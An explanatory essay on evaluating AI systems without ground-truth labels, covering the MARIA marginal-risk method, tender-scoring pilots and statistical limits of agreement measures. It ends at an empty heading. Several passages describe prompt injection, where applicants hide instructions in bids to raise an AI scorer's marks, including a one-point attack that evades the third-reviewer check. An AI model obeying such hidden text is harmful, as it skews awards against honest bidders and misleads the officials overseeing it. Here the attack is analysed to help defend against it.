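# Evaluating AI systems in software workflows without ground-truth labels

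## Why correct answers are missing and what is measured instead

Testers usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its outputs with ground-truth labels, which give the correct output or true outcome for each input. Many organisations want to use AI for work for which they have no such labels. For example, an organisation might pay two people to read every application it receives. Each reader scores the application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third reader steps in when the two weighted totals differ by more than a point. A team proposes replacing one of the first two readers with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text that can read the application and return a score. The organisation has years of old scores on file, but nobody knows which were correct, so it can't count the errors made by either the model or the readers.

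When an LLM writes a code change, a software team can see whether the program crashes, but it is harder to tell whether the program does what its users need. This is because a correct version for comparison is often unavailable outside the laboratory, as Valentin, Madadi and colleagues point out in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025).

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the application-scoring case to introduce marginal risk assessment without ground truth, a method from researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Evaluators compare the AI system with the process it would replace, without trying to find out how often the system is right. They use label-free criteria, which are measures of behaviour that can be computed without ground-truth labels. Chen and colleagues group these criteria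 under predictability, capability and interaction dominance.

### Four reasons for missing labels

Some correct answers are missing because the outcome can never be observed. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. The same is true of loan applicants a bank turns down and candidates a firm does not hire, two further examples from *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. These outcomes are not missing at random, so results from the observed cases can be biased. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing credit-lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy and fairness across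 all applicants.

Labels can also arrive late. A supplier that wins a contract may look sound for years before anyone discovers fraud or a breach of the rules, and by then the organisation may have replaced the AI system that recommended the supplier.

Correct answers are sometimes missing because producing them would take too much expert time. Chen and colleagues observe that three experts who each spent five hours on a research paper would reach a highly reliable judgement of it. At that rate, a conference with 1,000 submissions would need 15,000 expert hours.

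The last of the four reasons is that organisations withhold labels. An employer could record how accurate and fair its human reviewers are without much trouble, but many don't, because they are unwilling, have privacy concerns or never set up a way to do it.

The remedy depends on why the labels are missing. An organisation can pay for a small sample of expensive labels, wait for delayed ones and tell its staff to collect withheld ones. In practice, "no ground truth" often means that the organisation is unwilling to pay what the labels would cost. Unknowable outcomes are the hardest to deal with, but it is still possible to learn something about them. For example, judges differ in strictness, so one might release a defendant whom another would detain. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, the released defendants provide information about the detained ones. *Learning with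 Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* builds a statistical method on that fact.

Even a complete set of labels may record the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that decision-makers care about from the proxy measured in its place. Developers may train a model to predict the cost of care when doctors care about medical need, re-arrest when courts care about reoffending, or supervisors' reviews when a firm cares about job performance. In the medical case, the choice of label introduced racial disparities in access to health resources. Label-free criteria are also proxies, and they are usually further from the outcome than these labels.

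### The oracle problem in software testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a procedure. They also define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer, but note that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. When written specifications and automatic checks can't determine whether an output is correct, a person has to judge it.

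*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem of missing correct answers with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, it answers no. A tester can confirm this only because the calendar has a rule that a year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400. Most real programs have no such rule, so testers use partial checks. They can check that every year the function identifies as a leap year is divisible by 4, run the function twice on the same year and expect the same answer, or run two programs that should agree and treat any difference as a possible bug.

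Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Running the leap-year function twice is a complete check, since a correct function always passes. It is not sound, because a faulty function that calls 1900 a leap year on every run also passes. This is a consistent error, a wrong answer that a system repeats and that makes it look reliable. Repetition in this setting can therefore expose a fault but never rule one out. The check is even weaker for scoring applications, because a careful reader might defensibly give a borderline application a 3 one day and a 4 the next.

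Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending any verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which an LLM writes the oracle or acts as one, and in just over half of them the verdict rests on no specification. They also describe oracles that treat the existing code as correct, which catch later changes but miss any bug the code already contains. Comparing an AI system with the process it would replace likewise misses errors that the process already makes. If the human readers have long undervalued applications from small firms, a model that does the same will show high agreement with them.

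### What the three criteria stand in for

Chen and colleagues use "predictability" to mean how stable a system's outputs are when an input is repeated or changed in harmless ways, such as by rewording or reordering it. The simplest measure is self-consistency, the share of repeated runs on one input that give the most common answer. Evaluators hope it can stand in for reliability. If a system scores the same application 2 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, the applicant's score depends on luck, whatever the right score was. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a steadier system as less risky.

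Other researchers use the same word differently, to mean whether anyone can foresee when a system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but whose failures are not equally easy to foresee. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so its owner can tell beforehand which trips to avoid. Another succeeds and fails in such a complicated pattern that its owner can hardly plan around it.

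In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency and predictability separately for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, find the success rate *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². The result is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. To measure predictability, they compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. One of their tests is for calibration. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence.

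Calibration can be computed only if someone knows which tasks succeeded, while stability can be measured from the outputs alone. A manager deciding which of the model's scores to check by hand would get more use from being able to predict failures, but that kind of predictability can't be measured without labels.

Capability is how well a system can do a task. Evaluators measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers, by the system's agreement with human reviewers, or by comparing its speed and results with those of the existing process. When they use benchmarks, they hope that skill on questions with answers will carry over to work without them. When they use agreement as a substitute for correctness, they assume that the reviewers are mostly right. In their framework, Chen and colleagues treat higher capability as a sign of a more effective system,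 but they also assume that it raises the potential for harm when control is inadequate. A stronger coding model may make fewer mistakes and still do more damage with the same access to a company's servers. An evaluator therefore can't determine from a higher score alone whether risk went up or down.

Interaction dominance is how well a system does against another in automatically scored games. In a persuasion duel, for example, each system tries to shift the other's stated beliefs. An automated judge, which is a language model or rule that scores another system's output, scores the game. The games are meant as a proxy for robustness, on the assumption that some weaknesses appear only when a system faces opposition. An application worded to sway a machine reader would be roughly this kind of opposition. Games also take few resources to run, and evaluators can run thousands of them in parallel.

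"Interaction" also covers how a system affects the people who use it, which a contest between two programs cannot capture. A human reader who sees the model's score first may shift their judgement towards it. In the user study behind *ChatBench* (2025), researchers put the same questions to AI models alone and to people working with them, and the conclusions of the evaluation changed significantly. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that assistance can improve today's decisions while changing what people later know, notice or can do. This matters a good deal if the organisation relies on the remaining human reader to catch the model's errors.

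Evaluators mostly measure the model or its output. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) covers 791 measures of AI ethics, of which 453 target the model and 337 its output, with some overlap between categories. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), people who take part in evaluations mostly label outputs as outside judges. The paper proposes measuring how much more harm a user can do with the model's help, but acknowledges that such studies are demanding to run.

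### Why "no worse than before" does not mean "safe"

The baseline is the existing process, human or automated, with which evaluators compare the AI system. Marginal risk is the risk of the new process minus the risk of the baseline. Chen and colleagues write it as

MR = R_new − R_baseline

where R is a list of separate risks, among them performance, security, fairness, privacy and cost. A positive entry means added risk and a negative one reduced risk. Since R is a list, the answer can be mixed: an AI reader may cut delays and open a new route for leaks of applicants' data. Chen and colleagues do not suppose that the baseline is free of risk. People accept it, they note, because it has caused no major failure or because nothing better exists.

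Engineers have long made comparisons of this kind. European transport regulation applies a principle called GAMAB (the French initials for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The statistical counterpart is non-inferiority, the finding that a new process is worse than the baseline by no more than a margin fixed beforehand. To claim that a system is safe is instead to claim that harm, meaning actual loss or damage to people, organisations or systems, is below a level that people have agreed to tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives examples from older industries, such as US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

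Suppose the two human readers wrongly reject 20 of every 100 deserving applications, and a reader paired with an LLM also wrongly rejects 20. Marginal risk on this count is zero, but 20 deserving applicants are still wrongly rejected. Whether that is acceptable depends on the total number of wrongful rejections, which the comparison does not show.

The choice of baseline can also hide gradual decline. AI developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a moving baseline lets total risk climb unnoticed, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with one's own previous releases a slippery slope. If each new version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten versions in a row can pass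 and leave the process ten points worse than it began. Comparing each version with the original process would catch this decline.

Percentages can also mislead, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The largest gap is between the proxy and the harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the marginal-risk pattern to the assessment of tenders. Across 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with an AI and a human than with two humans, and the paper presents this as support for a marginal safety claim. The figure counts disagreements between reviewers, not contracts that went to a fraudulent bidder or what those contracts cost. A sample of 200 is also likely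 to miss rare failures, which may account for most of the damage. A failure that occurs in one case in a thousand has about an 82% chance of not appearing in the sample. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and some are catastrophic, and Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score. An average would make an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% look better than it is.

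An organisation that wants to get from "the scores are no worse" to "the process is safe" must also believe three things: the old process was tolerable, the AI system does not bring new kinds of harm that the chosen measures miss (such as instructions to the model that an applicant hides in the text), and the measures track harm. Chen and colleagues assume versions of the first two in their case study. Researchers can test the third wherever the correct answers or the damage eventually become known, by checking whether harm falls when the measures improve.

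## The marginal-risk method and its pilot in tender evaluation

Researchers at Data61 have described two trials of MARIA, their marginal-risk method. In both, an AI system replaced one of the two people who normally assess each document. The later report, on government tenders, concludes that the organisation can safely adopt the AI-based process, and includes enough figures for readers to check that conclusion.

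### Metrics, assumptions and steps

Chen and colleagues list nine kinds of risk that may rise or fall when an AI system replaces an existing process: performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. For most of these, evaluators measure how the systems behave and infer the change in risk from that. Chen and colleagues give no formula for the inference, so two teams could see the same drop in self-consistency and disagree about what it means for fairness.

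They suggest five metrics for predictability. Two are self-consistency and input stability. A third, cross-consensus, measures agreement between copies of one system, or between independent systems given the same input. Control stability measures how smoothly the output changes when someone adjusts a setting such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers. Uncertainty governance measures whether a system hesitates or abstains more often as its inputs become more ambiguous.

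Evaluators can measure capability using the underlying model's benchmark scores and the whole system's accuracy, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. They measure interaction dominance using win rates in games of persuasion, prediction and message compression.

Some of these metrics still need labels, including accuracy and the curves of confidence against accuracy that Chen and colleagues suggest for checking uncertainty.

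The method also assumes that neither system has learned from the other's data. A model trained on an organisation's past scores would learn to imitate its reviewers, so its agreement with them would be weak evidence that it can judge an application.

The procedure has fifteen steps in four phases:

1. Setup and data preparation (steps 1–3). Evaluators state the scope and their assumptions, gather realistic inputs, choose a baseline and select metrics. They may use one, two or all three of the criteria.
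2. Comparative analysis and alignment (steps 4–6). They run both systems on identical inputs, compute the metrics, and look for places where the systems diverge and for the cause.
3. Calibration and risk exploration (steps 7–11). They repeat trials to check that the metrics and any automated judges are stable, correct for systematic bias, and study the cases on which the systems agree and disagree. If they have chosen games, they run them on the disputed cases. They also record which assumptions held.
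4. Aggregation and interpretation (steps 12–15). They rescale the metrics so that higher is always better, combine them, decide whether one system dominates the other, and report every choice they made.

Chen and colleagues' procedure allows for a few real labels. When a human and an AI system disagree, they advise evaluators to save expert checks for critical or high-risk cases. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it leaves unchecked the cases where the human and the AI system agree.

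The bias correction in step 8 can introduce errors. Suppose a model scores applications half a point lower than human readers do. Shifting its scores up by half a point will improve agreement, but if the readers were too generous, the corrected scores will be too high as well. Evaluators need some correct scores to tell whether the model or the readers were wrong.

### When one system dominates another

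In step 14, evaluators apply a test that economists call Pareto dominance. One system dominates another only if it is no worse on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. If each system is better on some dimension, evaluators call the two incomparable and name the further tests or assumptions that could show which is better.

The scores below are invented. Each runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

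| Metric | Two humans | One human and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 90 | 94 |
| Agreement between the two readers | 80 | 80 |
| Throughput | 40 | 70 |
| Input stability (added later) | 97 | 93 |

The AI–human pair scores better on two of the first three metrics and ties on the other, so it dominates. When evaluators add input stability, the two processes become incomparable, even though the earlier scores are unchanged.

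Dominance becomes rarer as the list of metrics grows. If each comparison were a coin toss with no ties, a new system would dominate the old one in 1 of 16 evaluations with four metrics and in 1 of 1,024 with ten. A team that wants approval can therefore improve its chances by leaving metrics out. Chen and colleagues reduce this temptation by having evaluators choose metrics before generating any outputs and report their choices, but don't ask for a list of the metrics the team considered and dropped.

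The rule also does not account for chance. If the AI–human pair had scored 79.9 for agreement instead of 80, it would not have dominated even on the first three metrics, though another run might have reversed such a small gap.

Step 13 allows evaluators to weight the same scores to produce a ranking. With equal weights, the AI–human pair ranks first, with 84.25 to the human pair's 76.75. If input stability gets 70% of the weight, agreement 20% and the other two scores 5% each, the human pair ranks first, with 90.4 to 89.3. The ranking depends on how much the organisation values speed relative to stability, which testing cannot determine.

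The method treats higher capability as both useful and potentially harmful, so it also isn't obvious whether a high capability score should count for or against a system.

### The case for comparing processes

If an organisation that receives thousands of applications turns down an AI system, it will go on using human readers, who also make errors. Chen and colleagues point out that people often accept existing processes without having quantified their inconsistencies and biases. An organisation that demands proof that the AI system's absolute risk is low, but has never asked this of its readers, may keep the worse of the two processes.

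A difference can also be easier to measure accurately than either of the quantities being compared. A kitchen scale that adds 50 grams to everything still gives the right difference between two weights. Similarly, vague scoring criteria or unusually hard test applications will distort the results of both processes, and some of the error will cancel when evaluators subtract one result from the other.

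The comparison is useful even when it produces no overall winner. It may show that a model and a human reader differ mainly on one criterion, so the organisation can rewrite that criterion or focus its limited expert time on it. Because most of the metrics are automatic and need few resources, a team can repeat the comparison whenever the software changes. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a short summary of marginal risk with every release, including the baseline, the main differences and any calibration.

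In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also compare risk with and without AI, but they estimate the absolute baseline first. For cyberattacks, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does when attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each factor. The result is an amount, such as expected damage in dollars a year, that a regulator can compare with a limit. This takes a lot of expert time, and the result depends heavily on judgement because there are few records of harm caused with AI. MARIA takes much less work, but an evaluator who uses it can't say how large the remaining risk is.

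The argument that errors cancel holds only if a flaw in the measurement affects both processes equally. Agreement between reviewers may not meet this condition. Two officers who trained together may have picked up the same habits, which would raise their agreement without making their scores more accurate. A model without those habits would then look worse than it is. A model can also look better than it is if it produces safe, middling scores that rarely differ much from anyone's.

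### What the first trial found

Chen and colleagues' case study covers only the first two phases of the method and includes no games. The AI system scored each application ten times with the same prompt, and then scored reworded and reordered versions. The team compared human–human pairs with human–AI pairs on agreement, frequency of third reviews, fairness, security and speed.

They report the findings in words, without rates, confidence intervals or the number of applications. Both the human reviewers and the AI system gave stable scores when they repeated an assessment. It's unclear how the humans repeated theirs, because the description of the repeated runs mentions only prompts. The AI system's scores differed systematically from the humans' and were slightly more sensitive to changes in wording and order.

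Human–AI agreement was moderate and generally lower than human–human agreement, and the disagreements clustered on particular criteria. Using the AI system changed how often a third reviewer had to step in, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether the frequency rose or fell. A preliminary analysis suggested a mild shift in favour of large vendors on criteria that reward capacity. Reviews became faster, but the AI system introduced two security problems: prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the model in a document, and data leakage.

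The study stopped well before step 14, but a reader can apply the dominance rule to its findings. The process with the AI system was faster, but it was slightly less stable under rewording, its reviewers agreed less, and it was more exposed to attack. Neither process dominates the other, so the organisation would have to decide how much added risk to accept for the time saved.

### From a comparison to a safety claim

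In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the method to argue that a particular system is safe enough to adopt. Four of them also wrote the MARIA paper, so this isn't an independent test. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, consisting of a claim, the evidence for it and an explanation of why the evidence supports it.

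Lee and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for work without correct answers. Its main claim is that the AI system is at least as safe as a named comparator on chosen proxy metrics. Developers support this claim with results on predictability, capability and games, which they combine into an index of marginal risk. They then show that the new process's risk exceeds the old one's by no more than a set margin. They also have to justify the choice of comparator, and the recommended evidence includes expert panels' judgments of how likely each system is to cause harm.

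The pilot, on government tenders, used only part of this pattern. Two human reviewers had previously scored the tenders, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced one of them. The team gave it each tender, the policy documents and the scoring rubric, but did not train it on past decisions because this would have inflated its agreement with the reviewers. Lee and colleagues report no games and no combined index. They also give no separate argument for the comparator, on the grounds that government policy already accepts review by two humans.

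Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic tenders from historical scoring rubrics and had human pairs and AI–human pairs assess them. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the AI–human pairs. They set an acceptance threshold of 5% and concluded that the AI-based process could safely run alongside the existing one or partly replace it. They also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications but published no figures for either.

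The two Data61 reports appear to disagree. Chen and colleagues found that a human and an AI system agreed less than two humans did, while Lee and colleagues found the human-AI pair slightly more consistent than two humans. The data may explain the difference, since Lee and colleagues used synthetic tenders and Chen and colleagues don't say where their documents came from.

The reports may also measure different things. Suppose two humans give an application 3.0 and 3.1, and a model gives it 3.6. The model's score is further from either human's than theirs are from each other, so agreement on scores falls. But no gap exceeds one point, so nobody calls a third reviewer, and the rate of inconsistent decisions stays the same. Neither report includes the scores needed to check whether this happened.

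### Testing the figures from the pilot

In a non-inferiority test, evaluators fix the margin and then estimate the difference between the new process and the old one, with a confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies below the margin, they conclude that the new process is non-inferior. If the interval crosses the margin, they cannot conclude this, even if the new process did better in the sample.

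If the pilot's percentages are shares of 200 independent cases for each kind of pair, the difference is −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3.5 to +3.1. The data are therefore compatible with an AI–human process that is clearly more consistent than the human one, and with one that is inconsistent twice as often. A paired analysis would be more suitable because both kinds of pair assessed the same 200 tenders. It would give a narrower interval if the two kinds of pair tended to be inconsistent on the same tenders, but Lee and colleagues don't publish the case-by-case results it requires.

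The upper end of the interval is below 5 points, so on this reading the pilot passes a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. But that margin is very generous for a baseline of 3%, because it would accept a rise to almost 8%. Lee and colleagues do not explain why they chose 5%. The same data would fail with a 1-point margin. If both kinds of pair had a true rate of 3%, evaluators would need about 4,600 independent cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of passing at that margin.

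Lee and colleagues also misapply the threshold. They correctly state that non-inferiority requires the difference not to exceed the margin. But when they report the result, they use 2.8% as the difference, although it is the AI–human pair's own rate. This instead tests whether the new process's rate is below 5%.

The pilot's support for that claim is borderline. Five inconsistent cases out of 200 would be a rate of 2.5%, and six would be 3%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 200 would contain five or fewer such cases about 6% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time, so neither result shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

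No whole number of cases gives the published figure, since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. The percentages may be averages over several reviewers, a measure of the gap between scores, or counts of scores on separate criteria. With five criteria per tender, for example, there would be 1,000 scores, and 28 inconsistent ones would make 2.8%. Scores within one tender are not independent, though, so the sample would be less informative than its size suggests. Lee and colleagues do not define an inconsistent case, so the intervals above only show how much uncertainty to expect on the most natural reading.

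In risk management, "margin" can also mean a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this as an allowance for assessors' possible mistakes, such as failing to bring out a model's full abilities in tests or relying on safeguards that users later bypass. A safety margin makes a limit stricter. An organisation that can tolerate an inconsistency rate of 5% and wants a safety margin of 2 points would approve only systems that score 3% or less. A non-inferiority margin instead permits the new process to be worse by a certain amount. A team that uses only a non-inferiority margin allows for a decline in quality but not for errors in its own tests.

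### A government trial on real applications

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has tried a similar arrangement on real applications from IT suppliers. Officers rate a case study of each supplier's past work on the same 1-to-5 scale and with the same one-point threshold. iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews* describes a test on 268 past applications. Scores from two humans were within a point of each other 81% of the time, and scores from a human and the model were within a point 84% of the time. The average gap was 0.92 points between two humans and 0.76 between a human and the model.

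*DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) reports that the agency worked with Data61. Neither Data61 paper names the organisation it studied, so it isn't clear whether the trials belong to the same project.

The DTA's figures are clearer than those from the synthetic tenders because the DTA specifies what counts as agreement. The 3-point advantage is still uncertain. If the two rates came from separate samples of 268, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +9 points. The agency planned to repeat the test on 6,448 applications, which would narrow the interval to about 1.3 points on either side of the result.

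A larger sample would not show whether the model scores case studies well, because these two measures favour scores near the middle of the scale. A program that gave every case study a 3, regardless of its content, would be within a point of any officer who gave a 2, 3 or 4. If officers gave a 1 or a 5 to only 16% of case studies, this program would reach 84% agreement.

A program that always answers 3 could also beat the human pairs on the average gap. If two officers gave 2s, 3s and 4s equally often and independently of each other, their scores would differ by 0.89 points on average, while the program's scores would differ from an officer's by only 0.67. Nothing suggests that the DTA's model behaved like this, but agreement and average gap can't rule it out. The agency's third measure, the correlation between the two sets of ratings, could detect this behavior, because a constant score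 doesn't rise and fall with the officers' ratings. iTnews gives no figures for that correlation.

The agency designed the live process to limit what the model can do. Pollock reports that a human evaluator scores every application the model scores, and that the model cannot mark an application as unsuccessful. If the two scores differ significantly, or if the case study receives an "unacceptable" rating, the agency sets the model's score aside and brings in a second human. DTA's *AI transparency statement*, in a copy kept by ANU Cybernetics, gives February 2026 as the date for introducing the process.

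These rules protect applicants from a model that is much harsher than the human reader. They do less to protect the public from a supplier whom both the model and the reader overrate, because the agency calls in a second human reader only when the two disagree or the rating is very low.

The arrangement also depends on the human scoring the application independently, and a recent American dispute shows how easily this can go wrong. An analyst for the US Army tested an AI platform on real proposals for a contract at White Sands Missile Range, and its reports reached the contracting officer and two members of the evaluation board. According to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*, the government described the exercise as a test for future procurements and said the reports played no part in the decision.

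In September 2026, the US Court of Federal Claims noted that parts of the Army's evaluation were nearly identical to an AI-generated assessment. It still rejected the challenge to the $449 million contract, because the losing bidder had not connected the use of AI to any error in the evaluation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*. Anyone measuring agreement between the board and the AI needs to know whether the board saw the AI's text first, because matching conclusions count as two pieces of evidence only if the reviewers reached them separately.

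### How repeated comparisons let quality fall

Clinical trial statisticians use the word "biocreep" for the gradual decline that a moving baseline can hide. A new drug may pass a trial despite being slightly worse than the standard treatment. If it then becomes the standard, the next drug may be slightly worse again, and so on until doctors are prescribing something little better than a placebo.

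Lee and colleagues' pattern for software updates allows the same drift. They suggest comparing each new version with the previous one or with another system, and accepting it if there is no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks. This is a weaker requirement than non-inferiority, because a small test often fails to detect a real decline.

Suppose the old version is inconsistent on 6 of 200 cases and a new version on 14. The usual test would not find the difference significant. If the new version became the baseline, its successor could be inconsistent on 25 cases and also pass. The inconsistency rate would have risen from 3% to 12.5% in two updates, although neither increase was statistically significant.

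A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin would have stopped the first of these updates. With 200 cases for each version and the same approximation as before, the test would accept a version with 8 inconsistent cases against the original's 6, but reject one with 9. The test can still allow drift, and a bigger test set makes it more likely that this happens in small, well-documented steps. With 20,000 cases, the interval would be so narrow that a version with a rate of 7.5% would pass against a baseline of 3%. The margin therefore has to be a decline that the organisation would accept.

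Lee and colleagues' pattern does include one protection, a requirement that running safety indicators stay within bounds the organisation has declared in advance. Fixed bounds can stop a slow decline if nobody relaxes them after each update and the indicators measure something that matters.

The organisation can also keep comparing new versions with the original process, but this becomes difficult once the AI system is in use, because pairs of human reviewers stop scoring ordinary applications and there is no current human baseline. Under the DTA's rules, second human readings come mainly from cases on which the human and the model disagreed, which are likely to be harder than average. Sending a random share of applications to two humans who do not see the model's score would keep the baseline up to date, but it would take up some of the time that the AI system was supposed to save.

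A fixed comparison matters even to an organisation that never chooses to update its system. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI applications depend on models owned by another company, which may change them without notice. The process in use may then no longer be the one that passed the original test.

### Risks that the old process did not have

Chen and colleagues assume in their case study that the AI system does not bring new kinds of risk that overwhelm existing safeguards. They nevertheless find two new risks, prompt injection and data leakage.

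The case study gives readers a reason to doubt the assumption that makes the comparison possible. Its findings do not strictly contradict the assumption, because the existing safeguards might be good enough. However, Chen and colleagues report no mock attack of their own, though they recommend regular ones, along with secure handling of inputs and careful logging.

The third reviewer would catch a crude attack, such as hidden text that makes the model give an application 5 when the human gives it 2. A smaller attack could succeed. If the human and the model would both have given the application 3, but hidden text raises the model's score to 4, the gap is exactly one point and the third reviewer does not intervene. If the organisation averages the two scores, the applicant gains half a point.

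Bidders can also influence a model without hiding anything. Mondaq's *Can Local Governments In Western Australia Use AI To Assess Tenders* warns that they may tailor their responses to an AI system, for instance by exaggerating their experience or financial capacity. Bidders do this with human assessors too, so part of this risk belongs to the baseline. The risk that AI adds depends on how much more the tailoring influences the model than it would a human assessor.

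Comparing a new process with the old one offers little help when a risk is entirely new. Hidden instructions to a model do not affect a process in which only people read the applications, so the baseline risk from them is zero and the marginal risk is the whole risk they pose in the new process. To estimate it, an evaluator needs to know how often applicants will try the attack, how often it will work and what a wrongly awarded contract costs. Murray and colleagues estimate absolute quantities of this kind, which MARIA's users hope to avoid estimating.

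A trial on past or synthetic documents is also likely to underestimate this risk. The suppliers in the DTA's test wrote their applications for human readers, and nobody stood to win a contract from the 200 synthetic tenders. Once suppliers know that a model will score their bids, they have a reason to find out what raises the scores. A trick that works on the model may work on every application it scores, while one that works on a single officer helps only when that officer reads the bid.

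## What theory says agreement can and cannot show

Without known correct answers, disagreement between reviewers is more informative than the agreement that the tender trials relied on. When two reviewers give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong, whereas reviewers who agree may both be right or both be wrong.

### When disagreement proves an error

Valentin and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about LLMs that write code. They imagine asking a model for the same program many times, knowing that it may write a different one each time, and running the programs on realistic inputs. They define two quantities:

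- The error, E, is the probability that a randomly chosen program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input.
- The disagreement, D, which they call incoherence, is the probability that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input.

An evaluator needs correct outputs to measure E, but can measure D by running the programs and comparing the results. The theorem links the two:

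D ≤ 2E

If two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong, because they can't both match the correct output. The probability that they differ is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities of being wrong. Both programs come from the same model, so each is wrong with probability E, and the probability that they differ is at most 2E.

The error is therefore at least half the disagreement. Suppose 70% of a model's programs are correct and the other 30% share one wrong behaviour on every input. Two programs differ when one comes from each group, which happens with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The evaluator can conclude that the error is at least 0.21. The actual error is 0.30. The table compares this case with three others.

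| Programs the model writes | Disagreement | Guaranteed minimum error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% correct, 30% all wrong in different ways | 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.30 |
| 70% correct, 30% wrong in the same way | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 30% correct, 70% wrong in the same way | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| All wrong in the same way | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the disagreement cannot tell the two middle rows apart. In the last row, the model's answers always agree with each other and are always wrong.

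The proof does not require the programs to make independent mistakes. Shared errors reduce disagreement, which makes the guaranteed minimum less useful but not false.

The same reasoning applies to two different reviewers, whose error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. It also applies to numerical scores. If two scores are more than a point apart, at least one is more than half a point from the correct score. In the DTA's trial, two humans were more than a point apart on 19% of applications. If every application had a correct score, at least 9.5% of the human scores were off by more than half a point. The agency could have calculated this minimum for its existing process without any labels, although the true figure could be much higher.

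### What a run of agreements proves

An evaluator needs fairly few tests to show that two programs rarely disagree. If they disagreed more than 1% of the time, the chance of 299 comparisons in a row without a disagreement would be below 5%. Seeing no disagreement in 299 comparisons therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is at most 1%. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point at the same confidence takes far more comparisons, 18,445 by Valentin and colleagues' formula.

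The 95% confidence applies only to the disagreement rate. After 299 comparisons without a disagreement, the error rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because all the programs could share a fault.

Each comparison should also use a newly generated pair of programs. To save money in their test on 16 models, Valentin and colleagues generated ten programs per task and compared those repeatedly. A clean result is therefore better evidence about those ten programs than about everything the model might write.

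Agreement also depends on which inputs are tested. A leap-year function that omits the rule about centuries gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. An evaluator who compares it with a correct function on those years will find no disagreement, but would find one by including 1900.

### Tasks with more than one correct answer

The theorem applies only when the specification allows exactly one correct output for each input. Many requests don't meet this condition. If someone asks for a program that sorts customers by age, two correct programs may put customers of the same age in different orders. If half of a model's programs used one order and half used the other, disagreement on a list with such a tie would be 0.5. The evaluator would conclude that the error was at least 0.25 when it was zero.

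Valentin and colleagues say their method never produces false positives, but this holds only under that condition. They acknowledge that the task descriptions in their benchmarks may be ambiguous. Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing a feature that all correct outputs share, such as the sequence of ages instead of names.

The condition is harder to meet when people or models score applications. A borderline application may have more than one defensible score, so a difference between two reviewers' scores doesn't prove that either made a mistake. In that case, the minimum of 9.5% for the Australian officers would no longer hold.

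### Metamorphic testing

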